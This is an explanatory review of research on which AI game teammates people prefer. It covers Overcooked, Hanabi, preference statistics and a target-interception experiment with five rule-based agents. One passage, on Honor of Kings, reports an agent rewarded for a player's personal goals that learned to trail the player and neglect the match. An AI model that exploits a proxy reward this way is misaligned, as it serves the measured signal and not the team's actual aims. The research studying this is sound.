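# Which AI teammates people prefer in collaborative games: complementary action, equal scores and deference

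## Games with an AI teammate and how preference is measured

Human-AI teaming is the study of tasks that a person and an AI system carry out together. Much of the research uses simple computer games, because a game gives the pair a common goal, keeps a score and logs every move. In this literature, an AI teammate takes its own actions in the shared task, while an AI adviser only offers suggestions. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish the two by independent contribution, because a teammate's actions change the outcome directly, whereas a user can ignore an adviser's suggestion.

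A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program can set its advice aside, but a cook whose AI partner is standing in front of the stove has to wait or walk around it. An AI teammate can also take the work a person was about to do, or do so much that little remains, even while raising the team score (the points the person and agent earn together). Experimenters have therefore started to ask which AI teammates people want to play with, and people often prefer one that doesn't produce the highest score.

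### Overcooked and Hanabi

One of the two standard test games is Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Carroll, Shah and colleagues, introduced the simplified version that researchers now use. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. At each step, a cook can move one square, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Each delivery adds 20 points to a shared score, so there are no individual scores to compare.

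According to the participant instructions reproduced in *CooT* (2025), both cooks act at the same time and cannot occupy the same location. In the Cramped Room layout, they constantly risk bumping into each other. Coordination Ring is a loop, which works well as long as both cooks walk round it in the same direction. Forced Coordination puts a counter between them, so one can only pass onions and dishes across and the other has to cook and serve. The remaining layouts, Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, reward a sensible division of labour more than careful movement.

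Hanabi is a turn-based cooperative card game. Everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The team tries to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a score between 0 and 25. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited supply of hints, for instance by pointing out all the red cards in a partner's hand. The rules allow no other communication. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, chose Hanabi partly because this restriction removes many other things that might affect a person's view of an AI partner. A bad partner in Hanabi can give hints that make no sense or misread the ones it receives, but it can't get in a teammate's way as it could in Overcooked.

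### Self-play and zero-shot coordination

The usual way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which the agent plays a huge number of games with copies of itself and the training algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. This produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to show why self-play can fail in cooperative games. In a competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and picks the branch that guarantees 3 points. If a human opponent blunders, the agent gets 7. Planning for a perfect opponent is safe because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. Planning for a perfect partner is risky. In a cooperative game, the agent heads for the branch worth 8 points, which the team gets only if the partner also makes the best move. If a human partner makes the other move, the team gets 1 point, the worst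 result available.

A second problem, unrelated to human error, is that agents that train together settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. In their own Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually allowed for traffic in only one direction. When a person walked the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave up and moved. Self-play agents from separate training runs are also often incompatible with each other, according to Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In tests by Siu and colleagues, the Hanabi agent with the best self-play result averaged 24.2 points out of 25 with a copy of itself and 13.5 with a pool of unrelated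 agents.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) points out that training against people instead would require millions of games with human players, which developers can rarely get. Researchers therefore aim for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner the agent did not train with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) pursued this goal with a modified form of self-play and tested the resulting agents in Hanabi with other AIs and with humans.

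At first the field judged success by score alone. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed Hanabi as a benchmark and set out a test for play with strangers. The agent sees ten games by an unfamiliar team, then takes one player's seat for a single game. Researchers repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the mean and spread of the scores. Score was a reasonable measure to start with because the agents had trained to maximise it and the whole team shared it. Most of the partners in such tests were other programs, so a questionnaire would have served no purpose.

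### How researchers came to ask participants

Carroll and colleagues did bring in people, 60 of them, through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each played all five Overcooked layouts with one of three agents, and the researchers compared average reward. The agent that had trained with a model of human play beat the two that had trained only with other agents. But since each participant met a single agent, nobody was in a position to say which they preferred. (The researchers also found that many participants weren't trying to cook at all. They watched the agent or stood in its way, apparently to see where it would break. With those games and some broken recordings put back into the analysis, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance, at p = .06.)

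Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, changed the design so that people could compare partners. Their 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with changing partners, and after every two games reported which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. The agent under test had trained with a pool of self-play agents saved at several stages of learning, so it had played with both clumsy and skilled partners. It earned the highest score, and participants preferred it to every alternative. Two of the lower-scoring agents had trained differently, one within a population of learning agents and the other with an imitation of human play. Their teams did not differ significantly in soups delivered, yet people preferred the agent that had trained with the human imitation (p = 0.003). A non-significant difference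 isn't proof of equality, so a small edge in score may have contributed. In the comments, one participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

Researchers now commonly ask players about their AI teammates. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of agent in random order and answered questions about their experience with each. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports ratings of fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance alongside the task scores, mainly to check that raising the score had not made the agent a worse partner.

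### Ratings, choices, rankings and the option to leave

Rating scales are the most common way to measure preference. A participant reads a statement such as "The bot was fun to play with" and marks how much they agree. Mayer and colleagues used eight statements, each rated on a seven-point scale. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used five-point scales to measure how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent an agent seemed. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, used a continuous scale and asked whether the partner was enjoyable, predictable and effective. Ratings are good for finding out what people liked or disliked, but they are hard to compare across studies when every team writes its own questions.

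Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) offer two standard questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers how capable and cooperative the partner seemed during one stretch of work. The Teaming Perception Scale covers whether the two felt like a team. It includes questions about the person's own contribution, on the theory that people must contribute to feel part of a team. They tested the scales on 409 people, in a cooperative card game, in conversations with a language model and with a decision-support system. Both questionnaires also have versions about human partners, so researchers can ask the same questions about a person and a machine.

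Another approach is forced choice, in which the participant plays with two agents and must pick one, with no option to call it a tie. This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, but it doesn't show how strong the preference was. The graded comparison that Strouse and colleagues used does. With three or more agents, researchers can ask for a ranking. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people ranked three partners, and 48 of them put the newly developed agent first, against 10 and 8 for the other two. That agent also had the highest average score, 476 against 356 and 370, so the ranking can't show whether people liked the way it played or just liked doing well.

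All of these instruments record stated preference, which is what people say they prefer when nothing depends on the answer. This includes the forced choice in Mayer and colleagues' experiment, because participants named the agent they preferred to play with but did not get an extra round with it. McKee and colleagues warn that participants may give the answer they think the experimenter hopes for, and that filling in a form may not resemble the decisions people make about AI systems elsewhere.

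Revealed preference is what people choose when the choice has consequences. To measure it, McKee and colleagues had 301 people play one round of a coin-collecting game with an agent and then choose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. McDonald and Gonzalez had 116 people play three rounds of Overcooked with each of three versions of an agent and then pick one for a tenth round. Those participants had to pick a partner, so their choice shows which version they liked best but not whether they wanted any of them. They also earned a bonus for every dish, so some may have picked the partner they expected to earn the most with. Most paid experiments on revealed preference have this problem, because the payment that gives the choice consequences also gives people a reason to choose by score.

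### The Bradley-Terry model

Forced choices arrive as a table of percentages, one for each pair of agents. The Bradley-Terry model places all the agents on one scale. It gives each agent a utility, written U, and assumes that the gap between two utilities fixes how often people choose one over the other:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = U_X - U_Y$$

The quantity on the left is the natural log of the odds. In one condition of the experiment by Mayer and colleagues, 82% of participants preferred an agent named Omit, which avoids any target the person is already pursuing, to one named Ignorant, which ignores the person. The odds are 82/18, or about 4.6 to 1, and the log of that is about 1.52, so Omit's utility is about 1.52 higher than Ignorant's. Only differences in utility affect the predictions, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves them unchanged.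 A difference of 0 predicts an even split, and a difference of 1 predicts that about 73% of people choose the agent with the higher utility.

Putting all the agents on one scale assumes that the gaps between them add up. In the same condition, 77% preferred Omit to a third agent, Delay (a gap of 1.21), and 79% preferred Delay to Ignorant (a gap of 1.32). Omit should then lead Ignorant by 2.53 and be chosen 93% of the time, but it was chosen 82% of the time. This difference is probably not strong evidence against the assumption, because the experiment spread 287 people over ten pairs. Only about 29 people judged each pair, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.

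The model becomes more useful once utility depends on things the researcher has measured. Mayer and colleagues write the log odds as a weighted sum of differences between the two agents:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(X_1 - Y_1) + \dots + \beta_n(X_n - Y_n)$$

Here $X_1$ and $Y_1$ might be the points that agents X and Y scored, and $X_2$ and $Y_2$ their ratings for how fun they were to play with. A positive weight $\beta$ means that people tend to choose the agent with more of that feature, and a negative weight means that they tend to choose the agent with less. The term $\beta_0$ accounts for any tendency to favour the agent that came first. Researchers fit the weights to people's choices to test whether preference follows the score or something else.

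### Bayes factors

Any such fit produces weights that differ from zero, if only by accident, so the researcher needs a way to tell which ones to take seriously. Mayer and colleagues use the Bayes factor. It divides the probability of the data if there is an effect by the probability of the same data if there is none:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}$$

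A Bayes factor of 7 means that the data are seven times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. The odds that the effect exists are then seven times the odds one would have given before seeing the data, so they are 7 to 1 only if those earlier odds were even. The factor does not measure how large the effect is. Mayer and colleagues follow the convention that values from 3 to 10 are moderate evidence for an effect and values above 10 are strong evidence. Values from 1/10 to 1/3 are moderate evidence for no effect, and values below 1/10 are strong evidence for no effect.

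A Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3 means that the data are inconclusive. Readers can easily mistake this lack of evidence for an effect for evidence that there is no effect. A high p-value cannot distinguish the two, because it may mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The Bayes factor can, provided that the reader looks at the number itself. For example, Mayer and colleagues tested whether people avoid agents whose path often crosses their own. The Bayes factor was 0.98 when the game offered few targets and 0.61 when it offered many. Both values are inconclusive, so they are no reason for anyone to change their mind about whether people dislike having their path crossed.

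## The target interception experiment and its five AI teammates

Agents trained in different ways differ in dozens of small habits, so when people prefer one agent, researchers can't tell from that preference which habit they liked. Mayer and colleagues wrote their agents by hand instead. All five run the same planning program and differ only in a few explicit rules, so if people prefer one agent to another, the rules that separate the two are the likely reason. No other study compares these behaviours so directly.

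The project grew out of research on AI advice. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), people intercepted moving targets while an AI assistant suggested the best moves. The study found that the suggestions neither helped nor harmed learning. The same group then put the AI into the game as a second player. Mayer and colleagues posted the results in February 2025 and revised them that October. *Cognitive Research: Principles and Implications* published the article in February 2026, with a second, smaller experiment that was not in the first version. The Honda Research Institute funded the work and took part in the design and analysis.

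### The game

The person and the agent each control a small square in a circular arena. Targets appear at the edge, cross the arena in a straight line at constant speed and disappear when they reach the edge again. A player earns a target's points by intercepting it, and only one player can intercept each target.

The person clicks on a target and the game steers them along the best course to meet it, so their main job is to decide what to chase next. They can switch targets at any time, and players also collect any other target they run into on the way. Every target is 1% to 50% slower than the players, but a late click can still fail. If the meeting point lies outside the arena, the person's square moves to the edge and stays there until the next click.

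A crosshair in each player's colour marks the target that player is chasing. The agent's crosshair is at a 45-degree angle to the person's, so both remain visible when the two chase the same target. People can therefore see that the agent is heading for their target before it arrives. In Overcooked, they would have to guess this from how the other cook was walking.

Targets are worth between 0 and 15 points. Their values follow a Beta(1,2) distribution, so a little over half of the targets fall in the bottom third of the range and only about one in nine in the top third. Both players have good reason to go after the high-value targets.

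When a player intercepts a target, the game continues to track its path invisibly and doesn't release a replacement until the target would have reached the edge. The number of points available in a round therefore doesn't depend on how well anyone plays, and Mayer and colleagues report every score as a share of that number. A fast agent can also use up the targets in the arena, so the person has to wait for new ones to enter.

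Mayer and colleagues ran the game with a maximum of either 5 or 15 targets at once. The two players often need the same target when the maximum is 5, but seldom when it is 15. If both chase the same target, one of them wastes effort.

The stated goal is the highest possible team score. Unlike Overcooked, the game also shows the person's and the agent's individual points, so people can see when they are falling behind.

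### The planner

The planner first lists every order in which the agent could intercept one, two or three of the targets, which gives up to 85 sequences with 5 targets and up to 2,955 with 15. It then simulates each sequence forward in time, so that each interception starts from where the agent and targets would be after the previous one. Mayer and colleagues stopped at three targets because the program had to keep up with a live game in the participant's web browser.

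Next, the planner adds up the points in each sequence and counts later targets for less. The rule Mayer and colleagues describe amounts to this:

$$V = \alpha^{K_1} v_1 + \alpha^{K_2} v_2 + \alpha^{K_3} v_3, \qquad \alpha = 0.9$$

Here $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the points for the first, second and third target. Each $K$ is the expected number of new targets that will have entered the arena by the time the agent sets off for the corresponding target. For example, suppose the agent can go for a 6-point target immediately, and two new targets are expected to appear before it can start towards a 10-point one. The 10-point target then counts for 10 × 0.9², or 8.1 points, and the plan is worth 14.1. Later targets are discounted because the agent may never pursue them if a better one appears first. Mayer and colleagues chose 0.9 after it produced good scores in simulations with both few and many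 targets.

The agent follows the plan with the highest value. The planner recalculates throughout the round as targets appear and the person intercepts some of them, but the agent switches plans only if a new one is worth at least 20% more than the current one. In the example, the new plan would need to be worth about 16.9 points.

Mayer and colleagues chose the 20% threshold in pilot studies. Participants found the agent erratic with a lower threshold and rigid with a higher one. So even the agent with no cooperative rules has one setting tuned to make it easier to play with. An agent that switched plans for every tiny gain might have been even less popular.

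### Five agents from one planner

The Ignorant teammate uses the planner unmodified. It receives no information about the person's clicks, so it will go after a target the person is already chasing if that target is in its best plan. The person affects it only by intercepting targets, which removes them from the planner's options.

Omit receives the person's clicks. The program removes the person's chosen target from the planner's list, along with any others the person will run into on the way, and the agent plans with the rest. If the person clicks on a different target, the program immediately makes the old one available to the agent again and removes the new one. If the person clicks on the target the agent is already heading for, the agent turns aside.

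The remaining three agents all follow Omit's rule and add another.

Divide stays on the opposite side of the circular arena from the person by considering only targets that it can intercept in that half. The boundary between the halves is perpendicular to the line between the person and the centre, so it turns as the person moves.

Delay pauses after each interception before it picks a new target. The length of the pause is based on how long the person takes between finishing one action and starting the next, using a running average of the last five times that gives more weight to recent ones. A computer can choose its next target almost instantly, while a person has to look around first. The pause removes this advantage, but Delay still plans as well as Omit does.

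Bottom-Feeder reverses the point values, so it goes for the available targets worth the fewest points. This would be a bad strategy for playing alone, but it is less foolish with a human partner, who probably wouldn't have pursued those targets.

Divide, Delay and Bottom-Feeder each add one thing to Omit's rule, so comparing any of them with Omit tests that addition alone, while comparing any of them with Ignorant tests two changes at once. Mayer and colleagues didn't try every combination. For instance, no agent paused like Delay but took the person's targets like Ignorant, so the experiment can't show whether people would like a slow partner that got in their way.

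### The participants and their task

Mayer and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed the 287 who gave complete answers. Their ages ran from 18 to 84, with an average of 35. Everyone received $5 for a session of about 25 minutes, whatever they scored. Before playing, they completed an interactive tutorial and had to show that they understood the game.

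Each participant played with two of the five agents. They played a three-minute round with each agent at one target limit, then another with each at the other limit, for a total of twelve minutes. Mayer and colleagues varied the order of the agents and the limits across participants.

The researchers also disguised the agents in the second half so that people would judge them afresh. Someone who had played with the green and purple bots in the first half would then play with a copper bot and a blue bot, without learning that these were the same two programs.

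After each half, participants rated both agents on eight statements, with the two sets of ratings side by side on the screen. They then picked the agent they preferred to play with and wrote a short explanation.

### Choices and scores

The table shows how often people chose each agent, averaged over its four possible opponents. An agent that people neither liked nor disliked would be chosen 50% of the time. The last column gives the main differences in score.

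| Agent | Chosen, 5 targets | Chosen, 15 targets | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omit | 65% | 62% | Team score just below Ignorant's at 5 targets and slightly above it at 15 |
| Divide | 49% | 68% | People's second-highest own score at 5 targets |
| Delay | 50% | 54% | People's highest own score at 5 targets |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% | People's highest own score at 15 targets |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% | Highest agent score and lowest human score at both limits; highest team score at 5 targets |

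People preferred every other agent to Ignorant at both limits, usually by a wide margin, which slightly inflates the other agents' averages. Without the pairings against Ignorant, Bottom-Feeder averages 61% at 5 targets and Omit 59%, while Divide and Delay drop to about 40%. At 15 targets, Divide averages 61%, Omit 59%, Delay 45% and Bottom-Feeder 34%. Delay was therefore fairly unpopular at the lower limit, although its pairing with Ignorant raised its overall average there to 50%.

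Omit was the only agent near the top at both limits. Divide and Bottom-Feeder changed places, probably because low-value targets are worth collecting only when there are few others.

Ignorant's high score came partly from points the person could otherwise have scored. With 5 targets, people scored less with Ignorant than with any of the other four agents (Bayes factor above 100). With 15 targets, the differences in human score were smaller, presumably because there were enough targets for both players.

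People also didn't always choose the agent that was best for their own score. At 5 targets, they scored most with Delay but chose it only half the time. At 15 targets, they scored most with Bottom-Feeder but chose it less than half the time.

For designers, the most important comparison is between the team scores with Omit and with Ignorant. At 5 targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest, and teams with Omit came close behind. At 15 targets, the Omit teams were slightly ahead of the Ignorant teams. Omit gives up targets that Ignorant would have taken, but the person seems to have gained those points.

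Mayer and colleagues conclude that the Omit teams did as well as the Ignorant teams and sometimes better. The claim that they sometimes did better goes further than the data, because the evidence for a difference at 15 targets is inconclusive, with a Bayes factor between 0.4 and 1 depending on the assumptions of the analysis. The experiment does show that a considerate agent need not be much less productive. Omit scored close to the highest-scoring agent and was about three times as popular.

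### The questionnaire

Participants rated each agent from 1 to 7 on these statements:

- "The bot and I were a team."
- "The bot was competent."
- "I understood the bot's intentions."
- "The bot understood my intentions."
- "I contributed more to the team's performance."
- "The bot was easy to play with."
- "The bot was fun to play with."
- "The bot and I had a similar playing style."

Ignorant's ratings differed clearly from those of the other agents on nearly every statement. The clear exception was "I understood the bot's intentions", on which all five agents did about equally well. People seem to have understood what Ignorant was doing, which they could see from its crosshair, so confusion about its intentions is a less likely explanation for its unpopularity.

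People's competence ratings didn't always match their preferences. At 5 targets, they considered Ignorant as competent as Divide and Delay but still didn't want to play with it. At 15 targets, they rated Bottom-Feeder the least competent, below Ignorant, apparently because they noticed it was picking up low-value targets when many better ones were available. They also thought Bottom-Feeder's style was about as unlike their own as Ignorant's was. Even so, they chose Bottom-Feeder over Ignorant 71% of the time at 15 targets.

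The participants' written explanations are consistent with this. One said that Omit "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate", and that it moved out of the way when they clicked on its target. Another liked Divide because it kept its distance and they didn't feel "crowded or pressured". One who played with Bottom-Feeder was pleased that it "didn't try to fight" over targets.

To analyse the explanations as a set, Mayer and colleagues had four raters mark each one as positive or negative and reduce it to a word or short phrase. They used software to merge repeated terms, and three raters then matched the terms to the eight statements, with strong agreement (0.868 on an index where 1 is perfect). Most explanations were about teamwork, and those about Ignorant mostly called it a bad teammate. The emphasis on teamwork deserves some caution because participants wrote their reasons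 just after a questionnaire that opened with a statement about being a team, which may have suggested the word to them.

### Predicting which agent people choose

Mayer and colleagues then asked how well one could predict a person's choice without seeing it. They fitted the Bradley-Terry regression twice for each target limit. One version used five measures from the game logs:

- the person's score
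- the agent's score
- the gap between the two scores
- the number of steals, meaning targets that the agent intercepted after the person had marked them first
- the number of times the players' paths crossed

The other version used the eight ratings. The researchers fitted each version to 90% of the choices and used it to predict the remaining 10%. They did this ten times, holding back a different tenth each time.

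The game logs predicted 62% of choices correctly at both limits, while the ratings predicted 84% at 5 targets and 81% at 15. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was also higher for the ratings. It was 0.91 at both limits, compared with 0.70 at 5 targets and 0.67 at 15 for the logs.

Five measures from the logs predicted participants' preferences with 62% accuracy, which is no better than a simple rule could do without the scores. The rule always predicts that participants will prefer the other teammate to Ignorant, and it guesses at random when Ignorant isn't in the pair. Ignorant is in four of the ten possible pairs, and it lost about 80% of its comparisons at 5 targets and 77% at 15. If participants were spread evenly over the pairs, the rule would be right about 62% of the time at 5 targets and 61% at 15. Of the five measures, only the score gap and, at 5 targets,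 the number of steals had clear effects.

The ratings' high accuracy in predicting people's choices also needs some discounting, because a person who has just called one agent more fun and easier to play with than another has almost stated their preference already. It is more informative to see which ratings predicted the choice. The table gives each rating's weight in the model, with the Bayes factor in brackets.

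| Rating | Weight, 5 targets | Weight, 15 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We were a team | 1.34 (over 7,000) | −0.03 (1.4) |
| Competent | −0.17 (1.4) | 0.07 (1.5) |
| I understood its intentions | 0.39 (2.9) | 0.42 (5.2) |
| It understood my intentions | 0.50 (5.0) | 0.82 (42) |
| I contributed more | −0.31 (2.7) | 0.09 (1.6) |
| Easy to play with | 0.01 (0.9) | 1.01 (291) |
| Fun to play with | 0.12 (1.1) | 1.72 (over 200,000) |
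| Similar playing style | 1.26 (over 5,000) | 0.69 (28) |

Only two ratings have at least moderate evidence at both limits: whether the agent understood the person's intentions and whether it played in a similar way. Perceived competence has almost no weight at either limit. Mayer and colleagues conclude that perceived performance didn't significantly influence people's choice. But the Bayes factors of 1.4 and 1.5 are inconclusive, so perceived competence may still have a modest effect.

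The change in the other rows is probably smaller than it seems. Being a team matters a great deal at 5 targets and apparently not at all at 15, where fun and ease matter instead. People may really want different things from a partner in a crowded arena. But someone who enjoys playing with an agent will usually also say that the two of them were a team. When ratings are correlated like this, a regression can give most of the weight to one of them, and a small change in the data can shift that weight to another. The individual weights are therefore much less reliable than the overall accuracy.

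Participants' explanations also differed from the weights. They rarely mentioned fun, ease or similar style, although all three predicted their choices at 15 targets.

### A second experiment with a bonus

Two features of the first experiment might have made scores look less important than they are. Participants filled in a questionnaire about teamwork just before they chose, which could have drawn their attention away from points. Their pay was also flat, so they had no financial reason to care about points.

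Mayer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 93 new people and the same five agents. This time, participants could earn an extra $2 if their team's total over the four rounds was in the top half of their experimental condition, and 40 did. Each person also rated the agents before choosing in one half of the session and after choosing in the other.

The order of the questions made almost no difference to the predictions. Game logs predicted 62% of choices in either order. Ratings predicted 78% when people gave them before choosing and 79% when they gave them after. So the questionnaire doesn't seem to have created the preferences it was measuring, although people who choose first may then adjust their ratings to justify the choice.

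With the bonus on offer, people chose Omit 74% of the time, Bottom-Feeder 59%, Delay 43%, Divide 42% and Ignorant 31%, with both target limits combined. In the first experiment, the combined figures were 64% for Omit, 59% for Divide and 22% for Ignorant. (The journal article also gives 58% for Delay and 49% for Bottom-Feeder. Those two don't fit the separate results for 5 and 15 targets, which average about 52% and 56%.)

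Mayer and colleagues report strong evidence that Omit became more popular and Divide less popular, and no evidence of a change for the other three. They suggest that money made people more likely to choose an agent that was both considerate and productive. This is plausible, but the evidence for Omit's gain looks weaker than the reported Bayes factor of more than 100 implies. If the agents appeared equally often, only about 74 choices in the second experiment involved Omit. By a standard test, a rise from 64% to 74% in a sample of that size has a p-value of roughly 0.1. Divide's fall of 17 percentage points is harder to explain by chance.

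The bonus was also a fairly weak test. It depended on the points a team earned, not on which agent the participant named as their favourite, so naming Ignorant would not have raised anyone's pay. At most, the bonus may have made people think more about the score.

People who chose between their two partners immediately after playing tended to favour the agent they had met last, while those who filled in the questionnaire before choosing tended to favour the one they had met first. The agents took turns going first, so this shouldn't have helped any one of them. It suggests that some people had no strong preference and chose whichever agent was easier to remember.

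## Taking the work the person leaves

Omit, Divide and Bottom-Feeder all use the same basic procedure. The agent estimates what the person is about to do, removes that from its own options and picks from the rest. This produces complementary action, meaning work that the person isn't doing and is unlikely to do.

In the interception game, an agent can easily estimate which target the person wants because the person clicks on it. But a click shows only the next target, so Omit can still take the one the person planned to pursue after that. Divide and Bottom-Feeder reduce this risk by leaving the person more than one target. Divide splits the work by space and leaves them half the arena, while Bottom-Feeder splits it by value and leaves them the valuable targets. In games with several kinds of job, an agent can also split the work by role, for example by cooking while the person serves.

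### Estimating what the person will do

Most games have no equivalent of the click, so the agent has to infer a plan from the person's movements. This is especially hard when the person is out of sight. The agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* continually estimates where its partner might be from where it last saw them and how far they could have walked since. It also predicts the partner's next few moves and, separately, their longer-term habits. With 12 unfamiliar artificial partners, it averaged 249 points in an open layout, compared with 166 for the best rival method. In the lowest-scoring layout, it matched its rivals. The researchers also changed how they generated its training partners, so better estimates may explain only part of the gain.

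Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, used a language model to estimate a partner's habits. Their agent plays a harder version of Overcooked, in which the cooks make burgers, beef can burn and orders expire. A simple program keeps the agent moving while the language model reads the record of the game, describes the partner's habits and suggests how to adapt.

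The researchers paired the agent with three scripted partners, one that only prepared beef, one that only prepared lettuce and one that only assembled burgers. The agent had to do everything else. Adding the guessed description of the partner's habits raised the score with 10 of the 17 language models but lowered it with the other seven, even though the partners never changed jobs. The overall average rose only slightly, from 44.2 to 46.6.

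With 68 human players, the description raised the average score by about 8 points on each of two maps. The standard errors were between 5 and 8 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. On one map, players slightly preferred the agent without the description.

### Dividing by value and by space

When the maximum number of targets rose from 5 to 15, Bottom-Feeder's share of choices fell from 67% to 44% and Divide's rose from 49% to 68%. These shares are averages over all opponents, and the direct comparisons between the agents show the reversal more clearly.

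| Comparison | 5 targets | 15 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose Bottom-Feeder over Omit | 56% | 16% |
| Chose Divide over Omit | 43% | 71% |
| Chose Divide over Bottom-Feeder | 39% | 61% |

With about 29 people per pair, the number who preferred Bottom-Feeder to Omit fell from roughly 16 to 5, which is hard to explain by chance. The number who preferred Divide to Omit rose by about eight, but that increase is less certain.

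Mayer and colleagues point out that Omit and Bottom-Feeder behave almost identically when targets are scarce. Given the distribution of point values, if five new targets are in the arena and the person goes for the most valuable, the best of the remaining four is worth about 7 points on average and the worst a little over 1. With 15 targets, the best one left is worth about 10 points and the worst about half a point, so Bottom-Feeder's choice looks much worse when there are many targets.

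The number of targets also affects how much the team loses when the agent leaves the valuable ones to the person. When there are only five, the person may well be able to collect the 7-point target next, so if the agent takes it, some of those points come out of the person's score. The person would probably have ignored the 1-point target, so the agent adds to the team's score by collecting it. When there are 15, the person can't reach all the good targets before they leave the arena. If the agent passes over a 10-point target for one worth half a point, the 10-point target may go uncollected.

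Bottom-Feeder treats a target's low value as a sign that the person will leave it. This works only as long as the person can handle all the valuable targets. With 15 targets the person no longer can, which probably explains the agent's low competence ratings in that condition.

Dividing by space has the opposite weakness. When there are five targets and the person is already pursuing one, Divide's half of the arena contains only about two on average. Those may be worth little or be about to leave, while a better target crosses the person's half and neither player collects it. With 15 targets, Divide has about seven to choose from, so it loses little by staying on its side, and the person has plenty of room. One participant liked a partner for "holding down an area of the platform".

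The moving boundary can also cause trouble, because a person who crosses the centre of the arena swaps the two halves. The agent is then on the wrong side and has to change its plan. A fixed boundary would avoid this, but the person would also have to stay on one side.

### Dividing by role

Both players have the same job in the interception game, so it can't be used to test division by role. In Overcooked, somebody has to fetch onions and somebody has to serve the soup. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which introduces software for running such experiments, includes a study of people playing Overcooked with an AI. People tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, with no observable change in the team's performance.

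This might mean that an agent should leave the deliveries to the person, who may enjoy the step that earns the points. However, the agent in that study could do most of the task alone, so a count of deliveries can't show whether people chose that job or took what the agent left them.

A fixed role can also stop being useful when the person changes roles. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports that users repeatedly switched between complementary roles during a single task. If a person who has been serving decides to fetch onions, an agent that always fetches onions duplicates their work, and nobody serves. This is a more serious failure than a bad division of the interception arena, where either player can still score without the other, because finished soup in Overcooked earns nothing until someone delivers it.

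### Learning from human gain

Hand-written rules are practical when the only job is to intercept targets, but in a large commercial game nobody could list everything a player might want a teammate to leave alone. Before Mayer and colleagues ran their experiment, Gao, Liu and colleagues had trained an agent to learn what to leave alone (*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, 2024). Their agent played Honor of Kings, in which two teams of five fight to destroy a crystal in the other team's base.

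The researchers, most of them at Tencent's AI laboratory, asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. Each could vote for up to five goals. The most popular was a high MVP score (the game's rating of an individual player), which received more votes than victory. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, have highlight moments such as killing several opponents in a row, and collect resources.

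Gao and colleagues started with Wukong, an existing agent trained only to win. To make it more helpful, they rewarded it whenever the player achieved one of these personal goals. In simulated matches with a program that imitated human play, this improved the player's personal results, but the agent followed the player around for the whole match and its team won far less often.

The researchers attribute this to a problem of credit. A good player gets kills without help, so an agent that just stands nearby is rewarded for them. It can learn that being near the player is valuable and neglect the rest of the battle. The goals probably contributed too. Following a player can help them take part in fights and kill several opponents, so the agent may have been pursuing those goals effectively but doing worse in the match overall.

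Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, tries to reward the agent only for the difference it makes:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G^H \mid s,a] - V_H^0(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the agent's action. $G^H$ is the player's total future reward for personal goals, with later rewards counting slightly less. The first term is the expected $G^H$ if the agent takes action $a$. The second, $V_H^0(s)$, is the expected $G^H$ from the same situation with the original Wukong as a teammate. The difference, $\Delta$, is the human gain.

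Suppose a player can expect 10 points of personal reward with Wukong. If the new agent follows them and they still earn 10, the gain is 0, although the direct reward would be 10. If the agent leaves them a monster and they earn 12, the gain is 2.

Training had two stages. The researchers first had Wukong play with the simulated player and trained a network to predict the player's usual reward. They then froze that network and trained the agent on its original objective combined with the human gain. An action received extra credit only if it produced more gain than helpful actions typically do in that situation. Half of the training matches had no simulated player, so that the agent kept its ability to win.

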